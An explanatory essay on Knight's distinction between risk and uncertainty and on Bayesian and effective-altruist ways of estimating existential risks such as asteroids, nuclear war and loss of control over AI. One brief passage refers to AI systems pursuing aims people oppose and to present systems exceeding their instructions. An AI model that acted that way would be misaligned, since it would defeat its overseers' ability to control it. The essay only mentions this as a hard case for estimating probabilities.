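# Knightian Uncertainty and Probability Estimates of Existential Risk

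## What is the difference between risk and Knightian uncertainty?

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from what is now called Knightian uncertainty. People face risk when they can take the probabilities of the possible outcomes from known chances or ample records, and uncertainty when nobody can justify a probability from either source. For example, a roulette player faces risk, while a government wondering whether two rival powers will be at war in thirty years faces, on Knight's view, uncertainty.

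More recently, the distinction has come up in a dispute about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Some researchers and philanthropists estimate the probability of such dangers, such as the chance that an asteroid, a nuclear war or an artificial intelligence beyond human control will wipe out humanity within a century. Critics reply that no estimate for the most serious of these dangers should be trusted, and they often cite Knight. His argument differs slightly from the one people usually attribute to him.

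### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why profit exists. In the theory of perfect competition, rival firms bid up wages and the prices of materials until these costs equal the selling price, and nothing is left for the owner. Changing conditions alone do not alter this result, because firms that could foresee every change would build it into their bids. Chance does not alter it either, as long as the firms know the odds.

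Knight illustrates risk with an example from the economist von Mangoldt, the bursting of champagne bottles. Producers can't tell which bottles will burst before they are sold, but they know from experience that a nearly constant share will. The loss therefore becomes a fixed cost, like labour, and customers pay for it. When a single firm has too few cases for the share to be stable, insurance can make the loss predictable by pooling the cases of many firms. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but a company that insures thousands of buildings can predict its losses well enough to set a premium.

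Knight then sorted probability judgments by how people arrive at them. With a perfect die, they can calculate the answer beforehand, and he thought it ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. He called this *a priori* probability and said it almost never occurs in business. The chance of a fire is a *statistical* probability. An insurer cannot calculate it from principles, so he has to tabulate what happened to similar buildings. The third kind is the *estimate*. A manufacturer who is considering enlarging his works adds up what he can measure, but the final figure is a judgment about a situation so nearly unique that he cannot collect enough similar cases. He cannot insure himself against having judged badly. In Knight's theory, profit is the income of people who bear this uninsurable exposure.

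Knight recognized that the line between statistics and estimates is not sharp. He held that cases range by degrees from a perfectly uniform group to a wholly unique exercise of judgment, and that nobody meets either extreme in practice. Since nothing is absolutely unique, people can always form a class of similar cases "if the bars are let down". The manufacturer could count how many past factory extensions succeeded. Forecasters today call such a set of past cases a reference class and take a starting frequency from it. Knight left open whether the manufacturer should adopt that frequency or assume even chances, but he was sure the manufacturer would give more weight to his opinion of his own judgment than to either.

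### Keynes on the amount of evidence

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published a treatise on probability in the same year as Knight's book. Its chapter *The Weight of Arguments* (reprinted 1978) argues that a probability expresses the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, but not the amount of relevant evidence, which Keynes called weight. New relevant evidence may raise a probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

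In Keynes's example, someone knows that one urn holds equal numbers of white and black balls but doesn't know the proportions in a second urn. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but the probability for the first has greater weight because more evidence supports it. (Daniel Ellsberg later built a famous choice problem on similar urns.) Keynes was unsure how to use the idea of weight. He thought that people could compare weights only in a restricted class of cases. Low weight suggests gathering more evidence before acting, but he could find no principle for deciding when to stop.

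Sixteen years later, Keynes was more definite. In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), he wrote that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was only slightly uncertain, and even the weather was only moderately so. His examples of uncertain matters were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. About these matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". War came to Europe thirty-one months after the article appeared, but this neither confirms nor refutes his claim, because he had not called war unlikely.

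Keynes thought that people still calculate in the face of uncertainty because they have to act. They behave as if they had a complete list of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability and ready to be added up. This sum is now called expected value. In uncertain cases, Keynes regarded it as a way of saving face. To fill in the missing figures, people assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants and that current prices already reflect what lies ahead, and they copy the majority. He warned that opinions with so little basis can change suddenly and violently.

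### Stating a number and justifying one

Knight held that people still form probabilities under uncertainty. His businessman makes the best estimate he can and is then likely to estimate the probability that it is correct. He expresses the result as a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and, as Knight added, "feels" toward it as he would toward any other probability. Someone who has to bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing only that the urn contains red and black balls, must act as if the colours were equally likely. But Knight denied that such a fraction measures anything outside the person who states it.

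Knight's claim is that no number can be justified, which is different from claiming that no number can be stated. Keynes had noticed the same difference at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. In August 1912 underwriters there quoted 60 per cent to insure against the election of Woodrow Wilson as president of the United States, 30 per cent against William Taft and 20 per cent against Theodore Roosevelt. The three figures add up to 110, so a broker who could place equal amounts on all three at those rates would make a 10 per cent profit whoever won. The quotations were exact and people staked money on them, but none had to be a reasoned estimate of a candidate's chances.

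In philosophy, a credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Anyone can have a credence about the end of the world, and people will usually give one if asked. The Knightian objection to a credence of, say, 0.05 is that the evidence doesn't support it any better than 0.005 or 0.3.

Economists have long disagreed about what Knight meant by the distinction between risk and uncertainty. On the usual interpretation, people have subjective probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (LeRoy and Singell, 1987) argues that this is a misreading. On its account, Knight agreed with modern theorists that people act as if they had such probabilities, and by uncertainty he meant situations in which insurance markets collapse, either because insured people grow careless (moral hazard) or because the people at highest risk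 are the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection). An essay on radical uncertainty from SUERF, the European Money and Finance Forum, disagrees. It argues that Knight and Keynes did deny that people can choose consistently among gambles on every possible event, and that they were right, because rational people decline to bet on most things. According to the essay, many people expected a pandemic at some point, but it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

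Knight's own words support LeRoy and Singell's narrower claim that he did not deny that people have subjective probabilities, since he describes people expressing their estimates as fractions. Their account of what he meant instead has less support. Where Knight defines risk and uncertainty, he says uncertainty arises because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to form a group of like cases. That reason concerns the available evidence, not the behaviour of insurance customers. *Knightian uncertainty: Through a Jamesian window* (2021), whose subtitle refers to the psychologist William James, stays closer to this passage. It argues that Knight was describing intuitive judgment, which formal theories of subjective probability do not capture, and that many real problems mix risk with uncertainty. Knight caused some of the confusion himself by calling the estimate a third type of probability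 and then insisting on how little it resembles the other two. Runde (1998), in *Clarifying Frank Knight's Discussion of the Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty*, found "an elementary confusion" in Knight's formulation and proposed another.

### Four kinds of doubt

In everyday speech, "uncertainty" covers at least four conditions that require different remedies. Knight's example of a champagne producer, with some invented figures, can illustrate them all.

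Suppose long records show that one bottle in twenty bursts. The producer still can't predict which bottles will burst, and more records won't help. This uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and it does her little harm, because over thousands of bottles the share she loses will be close to one in twenty.

A newcomer to the trade may accept the same model, in which each bottle has a fixed probability of bursting, but have only one small harvest from which to estimate that probability. It might be 3 per cent or 8 per cent. The newcomer is uncertain about a value within the model, and each further season of data reduces that uncertainty.

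The model may be wrong to assume that bottles burst independently. If a single hot summer can weaken every bottle in the cellar, losing half the stock is a serious possibility, even though it is practically impossible under the model. After recording ten mild years, the producer would be more confident in her 5 per cent estimate but would know no more about what a hot summer could do. Doubt about whether the model is adequate is called model uncertainty.

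Finally, there are possibilities that nobody has listed. A French winegrower listing the dangers to his business in 1850 would hardly have included phylloxera, a North American insect that later destroyed a large part of the country's vineyards. Knight included such cases almost as an afterthought, when he added to his list of uncertainties events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them can hardly be called an error of judgment.

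Knight's category of risk includes chance and, where records are good, unknown rates, while his uncertainty consists mostly of doubt about the model and possibilities no one has listed. A published range can look as if it covers all of these. A forecaster who puts a danger at between 1 and 3 per cent has often allowed for unknown values but may not have allowed for the model being wrong.

### Three hazards on the scale

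Such omissions matter because people use the numbers to make decisions. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of human extinction this century from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. With about eight billion people alive, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. If the true reduction is a hundred times smaller, the figure falls to 8,000. A donor choosing between the programme and an ordinary health charity could pick the programme on the first figure and the charity on the second. The two figures differ only in the assumed reduction in probability, which can't be estimated from past human extinctions because there have been none.

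Part of Knight's distinction loses its force for existential risk. He valued measurable probabilities because they let people pool risks, but nobody can pool the risk of human extinction, which can happen at most once and would leave no one to compensate. Knight also conceded that in a single isolated case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He doubted that sensible people ever regard a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts someone's whole fortune or life at stake. Extinction fits that exception better than anything in business does. Critics who cite Knight against acting on rough estimates of existential risk therefore need an argument that he did not supply. His question about the basis of a number still applies, and the answer differs between hazards.

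Among existential threats, asteroid impact is the closest to risk in Knight's sense. Astronomers can justify a rate for impacts of a given size because craters on the Earth and the Moon show how often bodies of various sizes have struck, telescopes have found most of the largest asteroids whose orbits pass near the Earth, and those orbits can be predicted with a thoroughly tested theory. But whether a large impact would kill everyone or only a great many people depends on harvests, food stocks and political order after a catastrophe that no society has lived through. The probability of *extinction* is therefore partly an estimate, even in this case.

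Nuclear war falls somewhere between risk and Knightian uncertainty. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, in 1945, when one side had them and the other did not. Analysts can add false alarms and crises to the record, but they have to judge how close each one came to nuclear war. The base rate also depends on the reference class. Counting the years without nuclear war since 1945 makes it look rarer than counting the wars between great powers over several centuries. To estimate the consequences, especially how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate and crops, researchers rely on models that they cannot test at full scale.

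Loss of control over advanced AI, in which AI systems pursue aims that people oppose and can no longer stop, lies furthest toward uncertainty. A permanent, worldwide loss of control would be the first of its kind, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers can observe present systems and count how often they exceed their instructions, but people disagree about whether such failures belong in the same class as the feared catastrophe. Other candidate classes group cases that are much less alike than Knight's standard allows. Past technologies that frightened people but did not destroy them suggest a low probability, while the fate of animal species that met a more intelligent one suggests a high probability.

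## Can every uncertainty be expressed as a probability?

Forecasters have far more evidence about asteroid impacts than about loss of control over AI. Bayesians hold that this gap does not change how a rational person should decide. They argue that she must act on whatever evidence she has, and that if her choices are consistent, she will act as if she had assigned a probability to every outcome. On this view, Knight's distinction describes how people arrive at their credences but does not affect how they should act on them.

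In *Decision under Uncertainty*, Hill (2018) divides the Bayesian position into two theses. The first is that a rational person's beliefs can take the form of a single number for each proposition, and that these numbers obey the laws of probability. The second is that she chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how much she wants each possible outcome, weighted by its probability.

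### Beliefs as betting prices

In *Truth and probability*, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) measured the strength of a belief by what a person is willing to do or stake because of it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar view. In the simplest version, someone considers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, and names the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell it. If she says 60 cents, her credence in rain is 0.6. The method needs no records of past cases, so it applies just as well to a war that can break out only once.

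However, she can avoid a guaranteed loss only if her prices for the two tickets add up to $1. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. She will pay $1.20 for both tickets, and exactly one of them will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If both credences are 0.4, she will sell the two tickets for 80 cents and have to pay out $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. *Dutch Book Arguments* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020) explains that a Dutch book exposes an inconsistency, because the person accepts each bet separately but would refuse them together.

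The same reasoning supports the other laws of probability. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes a man called Joachim who is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. At those prices he would buy a ticket on the combination for 60 cents and sell a ticket on "astrophysicist" for 30. He is 30 cents down at the start and cannot recover it, because whenever his own ticket pays, he owes the same amount on the one he sold. (The article goes on to argue that sure-loss arguments of this kind fail.)

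One objection to the Dutch book argument is that people can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the argument assumes a link between degrees of belief and betting prices. Defenders reply that the bookmaker only serves to expose an inconsistency, and that Joachim's credences would be inconsistent even if no one ever offered him a bet.

A more damaging objection is that a person need not have a single price for each ticket. Someone who knows little about tomorrow's weather might buy either ticket for 40 cents or less, sell either for 60 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, because buying both tickets costs her at most 80 cents and selling both brings in at least $1.20. She is consistent, yet she has no single credence in rain. Philosophers represent beliefs like hers with a credal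 set, which is a set of probability functions. The sure-loss argument therefore shows that a person's prices must obey the laws of probability if she has one price for each ticket, but not that she must have one.

It is also hard to measure a person's credence in extinction with a bet. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless even to a buyer who is certain that it will, since nobody will be left to collect. An estimate of her credence has to come from other choices, such as how much she would give up to reduce the danger. Ramsey's full method can in principle handle this, because it does not rely on money. He started with propositions whose truth the person does not care about in itself, such as how a coin lands, and used her choices between gambles on them to work out how much she values various outcomes. He could then use those values to infer her other beliefs from her choices.

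### What Savage proved

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave this approach its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described an act by the consequence it would have in each possible state of the world, and asked which acts a person prefers to which. He proved that if her preferences satisfy seven postulates, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities to events so that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility:

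Expected utility of an act = sum over all states of (probability of the state × utility of the act's consequence in that state)

Savage did not assume that she has probabilities. He derived them from her preferences.

Savage derives judgments of likelihood from an agent's preferences mainly through four postulates. The agent can rank any two acts, and her rankings are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. When she compares two acts, she disregards any state in which both have the same consequence (the sure-thing principle). She never chooses an act when another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Finally, the size of a prize does not affect which event she would rather stake it on. The remaining postulates are more technical and allow Savage to convert judgments that one event is more likely than another into exact probabilities.

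Critics mostly dispute the assumptions that she can rank any two acts (completeness) and that she follows the sure-thing principle. Hill shows that rival theories typically drop one and keep the other.

Completeness is a strong demand. Someone comparing a programme against asteroids with a programme against engineered viruses may have no preference between them without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, making the asteroid programme slightly cheaper would make her prefer it, but often it doesn't. Bayesians answer that she has to do something with the money, and that doing nothing is also a choice. This is true, but a forced choice need not reveal a settled preference. She might pick one programme today and the other next week, so neither decision is enough to infer a probability.

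The sure-thing principle looks harder to deny. If a family would buy a certain house whether or not interest rates rise, they have no reason to wait for the central bank's decision. Savage wrote that, apart from the assumption of a simple ordering, he knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily. He offered his postulates as rules that a reasonable person would want to obey after thinking about them, not as a claim that people always obey them. People who understood the rules and still declined to follow them were therefore a more serious problem for his theory than people who broke them carelessly.

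### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg reported finding such people in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He asked people to imagine an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on the color of a ball drawn at random pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
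| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People choose first between betting on "red" and betting on "black", and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Very often they choose "red" and then "black or yellow", in both cases taking the bet whose chance of winning they know.

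No set of probabilities fits this pair of choices. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be a person's probabilities for the three colours. If she prefers "red" to "black" because it has higher expected utility, then *r* > *b*. If she prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason, then *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality. A dislike of risk can't explain the pattern, since every bet has the same two possible payoffs. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on either bet in the second, so she should ignore yellow and make the same choice between red and black both times.

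Ellsberg put the question to economists and statisticians informally rather than in a controlled experiment. He showed them the conflict with Savage's postulates and let them reconsider. A few, such as Paul Samuelson and Gérard Debreu, obeyed the postulates or said they would. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and those who persisted after reflection included Savage himself. Hill reports that later experiments have confirmed this tendency, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

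Ellsberg also used a pair of urns like Keynes's, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. Most people didn't care which colour they bet on but preferred to draw from the urn with the known mixture. Knight had expected people to treat an unknown mixture like an even one. Ellsberg remarked that if he had been right, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty would hold little interest for anyone studying behaviour.

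### Mistake or caution?

Raiffa argued that the common choices are a mistake. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet a person holds. Under plan A she gets "red" if the coin lands heads and "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Under plan B she gets "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. Someone who makes the common choices prefers plan A's bet whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it seems she should prefer plan A. But whatever the colour of the ball, both plans give her a one-half chance of $100, so she would gain nothing by paying extra for plan A.

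Ellsberg replied in his doctoral thesis that Raiffa had changed the problem. The coin gives each plan as a whole a known chance of winning, so it removes the unknown chances people object to. A person who cares about known chances can be indifferent between the two plans and still prefer "red" to "black" when there is no coin. This reply is consistent, but it requires her to give up the natural idea that mixing better options produces a better plan.

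A simpler justification, that the person suspects cheating, does not quite work. If she thinks whoever filled the urn put in few black balls to cheat her, she has a reason to choose "red" over "black". But most of the 60 balls would then be yellow, which makes "red or yellow" the better bet in the second pair. To justify both choices, she would have to suspect that the contents change with the bet on offer.

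Ellsberg thought people were responding to something apart from the prizes and the likelihoods. He called it ambiguity, and it depends on the amount, type, reliability and agreement of the information. A person might have a best estimate of one third for each colour and still know how little it rests on. In that case, he suggested, she may give some weight to the worst result that is reasonably possible. He expressed this as an index:

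Index = *c* × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − *c*) × (lowest expected value on any reasonable estimate)

Here *c*, from 0 to 1, is her confidence in the best estimate. Ellsberg gave a win the arbitrary value of 6 and set *c* at one quarter. "Red" then scores 2 and "black" only 0.5, while "black or yellow" scores 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5, so the rule reproduces the common choices. If a sample from the urn raises her confidence to three quarters, "black" climbs to 1.5 and "red or yellow" to 3.5. At full confidence each pair is level and she agrees with Savage. (At *c* = 0 she looks only at the lowest expected value, which is the maxmin rule.)

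The index gives a role to Keynes's weight of evidence. Bayesians can also represent weight, but they use it differently. Suppose a Bayesian regards every possible mixture in the unknown urn as equally likely. Her credence that the next ball will be black is 0.5 for both urns. If someone draws a black ball from each and puts it back, her credence stays at 0.5 for the urn with the known mixture and rises to about 0.67 for the other. Her credence moves more readily when she has less evidence. While her credence is 0.5 for both urns, however, she treats them alike in a single bet on the next ball. Critics object to this because, as Hill puts it, Bayesianism appears to leave the weight of evidence no role in choice.

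Ambiguity aversion can also cost money when choices come in sequence. Suppose someone holds a ticket on "red or yellow" and pays $1 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which she prefers. She then learns whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins $100, as she would have with her old ticket. If it is not, her new ticket pays only on black, while the old one would pay only on red. Her usual caution makes her prefer red, so she pays another $1 to change back. Either way she ends up poorer than if she had never traded. She can avoid this by foreseeing the second exchange and refusing the first, or by resolving to keep the new ticket, but then she has to act against a preference she has at the time. Hill describes such arguments as the main battleground between Bayesians and their critics. Some critics accept that their theories do worse over a sequence of choices but think the better treatment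 of evidence is worth it.

Another difficulty is that people don't avoid ambiguity consistently. According to Hill, if the urns hold ten colours rather than two, people tend to prefer the unknown urn. They seem willing to gamble that its odds are better than the known one in ten, which looks more like hope than caution about thin evidence.

This does not settle whether Ellsberg's respondents were right. Ellsberg declined to call their behaviour optimal, and admitted that conversations with the economist Thomas Schelling had given him doubts. The number of distinguished economists who make a choice does not prove that it is rational. But Savage had defended the sure-thing principle by appealing to what reasonable people accept on reflection, and by that test it is less secure than he had hoped. The respondents were willing to accept slightly worse odds in order to know their chances better,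 but only up to a point. Many still preferred the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black, but they eventually switched as the odds worsened.

### Leaving room for the unforeseen

A Knightian may object that the urn example is too simple, since everyone knows which colours are possible. The answer to a question about the distant future may depend on an event that nobody has imagined. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a Bayesian can allow for such events too. *Risk and uncertainty*, an essay on an online forum, quotes his argument at length.

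Soares considers whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease seventy years from now. Suppose his credence is 0.5. Most people picture medical research continuing much as it does today and leave out possibilities such as the collapse of civilization. Soares has thought of that possibility, so he can include it in his estimate. To account for developments he hasn't thought of, he asks how a typical surprise would affect the chance of a cure. He raises his credence if he expects most surprises to help and lowers it if he expects most to hinder. If he can't tell, he leaves it at 0.5 but expects it to change a great deal over the years.

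If Soares thinks it equally likely that in 35 years his credence will be 0.2 or 0.8, his credence today should be the average, 0.5. A person awaiting a coin toss also has a credence of 0.5, but she expects it to stay there until the coin lands. Two people can therefore state the same probability but differ in how much they expect it to change, and this difference will affect what they do. Someone who expects their credence to change has more reason to gather information, keep options open and postpone irreversible decisions.

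This answers the claim that surprises make a credence impossible, but it is less helpful for finding the right credence. Soares has to use past surprises to estimate how a typical surprise would affect Alzheimer's research, and they may be a poor sample of future ones. The forum essay otherwise agrees with him, but it also questions whether his method covers everything, because people cannot estimate the probability of a particular event they have never conceived of and can only assign some probability to "something else".

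### Numbers for events that happen once

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends such numbers on more practical grounds. It concerns events without a long run of similar cases, such as a landing on Mars before 2050. An engineer who has studied the rockets may call a landing "very unlikely", but people would also say this about reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by that date. If she says 5 per cent, her listeners know what she means, and a space agency that would act differently at 25 per cent knows what to do. Alexander rejects the complaint that giving such a figure implies too much knowledge. He assigns 50 per cent to heads on a fair coin, to heads on a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to either of two arbitrarily labelled outcomes of an unidentified process. In his view a probability describes the balance between outcomes,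 and anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind it can ask. Keynes had made the same distinction between a probability and the weight of the evidence behind it.

Alexander then considers Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Suppose they put the chance that a president will be impeached at 17 per cent. An oil trader will do better over the years by relying on their figures than by picking his own at random. If someone insists that 17 per cent is still not really the chance of impeachment, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" instead and go on using it as before.

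This answers an objection to the word, but the figure is credible because of the team's record on other questions whose outcomes are now known. A forecaster who gives a probability of human extinction can't point to a record of past extinctions. Alexander accepts that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than estimates about Mars, but still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. He writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50 per cent. This default depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Someone who distinguishes disaster, great benefit and little change, and knows nothing about any of them, could just as well start from a one-third probability of disaster.

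Alexander doesn't think people are in that position. They know that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. He arrives at a 20 per cent probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. But another person could weigh the same two facts and arrive at 2 per cent, and Alexander's defence of probabilities would not show which of them was wrong.

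*Risk and uncertainty* argues that a sharp division between risk and Knightian uncertainty would require some probabilities that people know with complete certainty, or others about which they know nothing, and that there seem to be no examples of either. Even a die may be worn, or someone may have swapped it. Even a new virus resembles earlier ones, and anyone can say that it is more likely to kill under a million people than over a trillion, which is more than are alive. The essay instead describes a continuum from very good grounds for an estimate to very poor ones. It quotes Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who conclude from the same idea that researchers who study only the hazards that suit rigorous methods will ignore many of the largest.

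The continuum between risk and uncertainty is hard to dispute, but Knight accepted it. The essay therefore refutes later writers who treat the two as exhaustive and separate categories, but leaves his position mostly intact. A difference of degree can still matter. Insurers who cover buildings against fire usually exclude war, and they can tell that fire is far easier to price without drawing an exact boundary between risk and uncertainty. The virus example is also weaker than it seems, because ruling out a trillion deaths does not help a health ministry decide whether to prepare for ten thousand or ten million.

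The essay borrows a comparison from the philosopher Dominic Roser, who argues that ignoring weakly supported probabilities is like a pilot with poor eyesight closing her eyes. He is right that she should use what she can see, but she should also allow for her poor eyesight by keeping further from the mountains than her best guess of their position requires. Roser separates having probabilities from deciding what to do with them. He believes that people always have probabilities, but rejects expected utility theory because, as a formal way of maximizing good consequences, it leaves no proper place for rights.

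### Coherent numbers and well-founded numbers

The betting argument and Savage's theorem are about coherence. A person whose choices meet Savage's conditions acts as if she had probabilities, whether for asteroids, wars or AI, but the theorem doesn't show that these probabilities have any basis. Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 0.001 in human extinction this century and another has 0.3, and each gives the remainder to survival. No bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either of them. Ramsey distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic" for this reason. With plenty of shared data, two coherent people will usually come to agree even if they start far apart, but nobody can collect such data on human extinction.

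Savage's theorem also cannot supply a probability to someone who is undecided, because it derives probabilities from preferences a person already has. A donor who wants a probability of extinction to help her choose between a safety programme and a health charity has not yet formed the preference from which an observer could infer it. She can still make up a number, and doing so may help her think and explain herself, but the theorem does not support that number.

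Coherence is nevertheless a useful check. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction this century at 10 per cent from AI and 5 per cent from all causes has made Joachim's mistake, and she can find it without any data. She could correct it by raising the total to at least 10 per cent or by lowering the AI figure to 5 per cent or less. She needs evidence about the hazards to choose between these corrections.

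## Do effective altruists handle risk well and uncertainty badly?

Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. The name dates from 2011, though some of the movement's organizations are older. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded in 2007, recommends charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, such as those that protect children from malaria. Open Philanthropy, a large funder that Karnofsky later led and that is now called Coefficient Giving, also pays for work on pandemics and advanced AI.

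Effective altruists usually compare causes by expected value. Suppose $1 million spent on mosquito nets would save 200 lives, while the same sum spent on a vaccine project would have a 1 per cent chance of saving 50,000. The vaccine project has the higher expected value, 500 lives, although it will probably save nobody. Longtermists, who think the most important effects of today's decisions lie in the far future, apply the same reasoning to existential risk. Extinction would prevent every life that might otherwise follow, so even a small reduction in its probability can have a very large expected value.

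This reasoning has influenced funding. In *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview with the philosopher, Pierson and Gibert report that Open Philanthropy increased its grants for reducing global catastrophic risks by 700 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Global health still received most of the movement's funding in 2022, but most members now put a longtermist cause first.

In 2022 the essayist Rohit Krishnan called effective altruism a constant fight against Knightian uncertainty. Critics who make this charge mean different things. Some say effective altruists have overlooked the problem. Some worry that whoever picks the highest of many rough estimates will usually pick an overestimate. Others say the movement considers uncertain outcomes but not uncertain values or the behaviour of other donors. Still others say it relies on expected value where other professions have given it up, or that it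 spends money on dangers for which there is hardly any evidence.

Effective altruist researchers have not overlooked uncertainty. Tomasik (2013) wrote in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* that it is very hard to know even whether an action does good or harm on balance. He suggested favouring actions that seem likely to help in many different scenarios, such as building institutions that benefit all sides. In *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?*, MacAskill (2018) told an effective altruism conference to adopt an attitude of "radical uncertainty". He said his Oxford colleagues had once counted nanotechnology among the existential risks but had come to think the argument overblown. He recommended more research, keeping options open, and work that looks good from many points of view, such as reducing the chance of a war between great powers. Greaves (2020), a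 philosopher, taught the movement's students about the limits of evidence. She has also written on cluelessness, the condition of being unable to say whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of its alternative. This does not prove that grant-makers took the advice.

### The optimizer's curse

Christian Smith was a research analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mainly responsible for its cost-effectiveness models. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argued that choosing the option with the highest expected value leads to predictable disappointment. Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, had formally described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse.

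Suppose ten projects would all do the same amount of good. An analyst estimates the value of each, and her estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. Her errors are as often too high as too low, so she has no bias towards any project. She funds the project with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 1.54 too high on average, because it contains the highest of the ten errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5, it will be about 7.7 too high. The overestimate also grows with the number of projects, rising to about 2.5 for a hundred projects and a standard deviation of 1.

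In this example the analyst's choice does no harm, because all the projects are equally good, though the result will disappoint her. The curse does more damage when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose five of the ten are well-studied health projects with errors of 1, and five are speculative projects with errors of 5. All ten are still equally good, but one of the speculative projects will have the highest estimate more than nine times in ten. A donor who compares mosquito nets with projects to prevent extinction is in a similar position.

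James Smith and Winkler proposed a correction based on Bayes' rule. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst describes how much good she expects projects of this kind to do and how much they vary. Statisticians call this description a prior. She then moves each estimate towards the prior, and moves it further if the estimate is rough. When the prior and the errors both follow the familiar bell curve and the prior has a mean of 0, the formula is:

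Corrected estimate = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 3, an estimate of 10 shrinks to 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 1. A better-studied project with an estimate of 3 and an error standard deviation of 1 shrinks to 1.5, so it now ranks higher. If all the estimates were equally rough, the correction would lower them by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged.

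Leading effective altruists had recommended this kind of correction long before Christian Smith wrote. Luke Muehlhauser, later a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, called the correction straightforward. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), Karnofsky told donors to adjust surprising estimates towards what they would otherwise expect, although he thought they could rarely do so with an explicit formula.

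### A correction without data

Christian Smith objects that donors don't know the prior. An organization can work out how much its projects vary if it has made many estimates and later measured the results. Few philanthropists have such records, and for a new cause there may be none. Yet the answer depends heavily on the prior, as the table shows for an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 under different assumptions.

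| Assumed standard deviation of the projects' true values | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 9.2 |

The error of 3 is also a guess if nobody has compared earlier estimates with results.

Smith calls the Bayesian solution a "wrong-way reduction", a term he takes from the writer David Chapman. A wrong-way reduction replaces a hard problem with a simple procedure that needs something people don't have. As a child, Smith knew evangelical Christians who turned to the Bible for answers about how to live. They could find a plain answer there about which god to worship, but not about whether to start a business. He thinks telling a donor to consult her prior is similar, because the advice works for some questions and its supporters then apply it to all of them.

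Where data were lacking, Karnofsky relied on intuition. He thought his brain drew on many reference classes at once to form a prior, and that writing down only the parts he could justify might make it less accurate. He preferred to present the prior openly as an intuition and let other people challenge it. Smith replied that anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula. If Karnofsky can't do the calculation, Smith argued, he may not have a prior, and he is recommending ordinary careful judgment described in mathematical terms.

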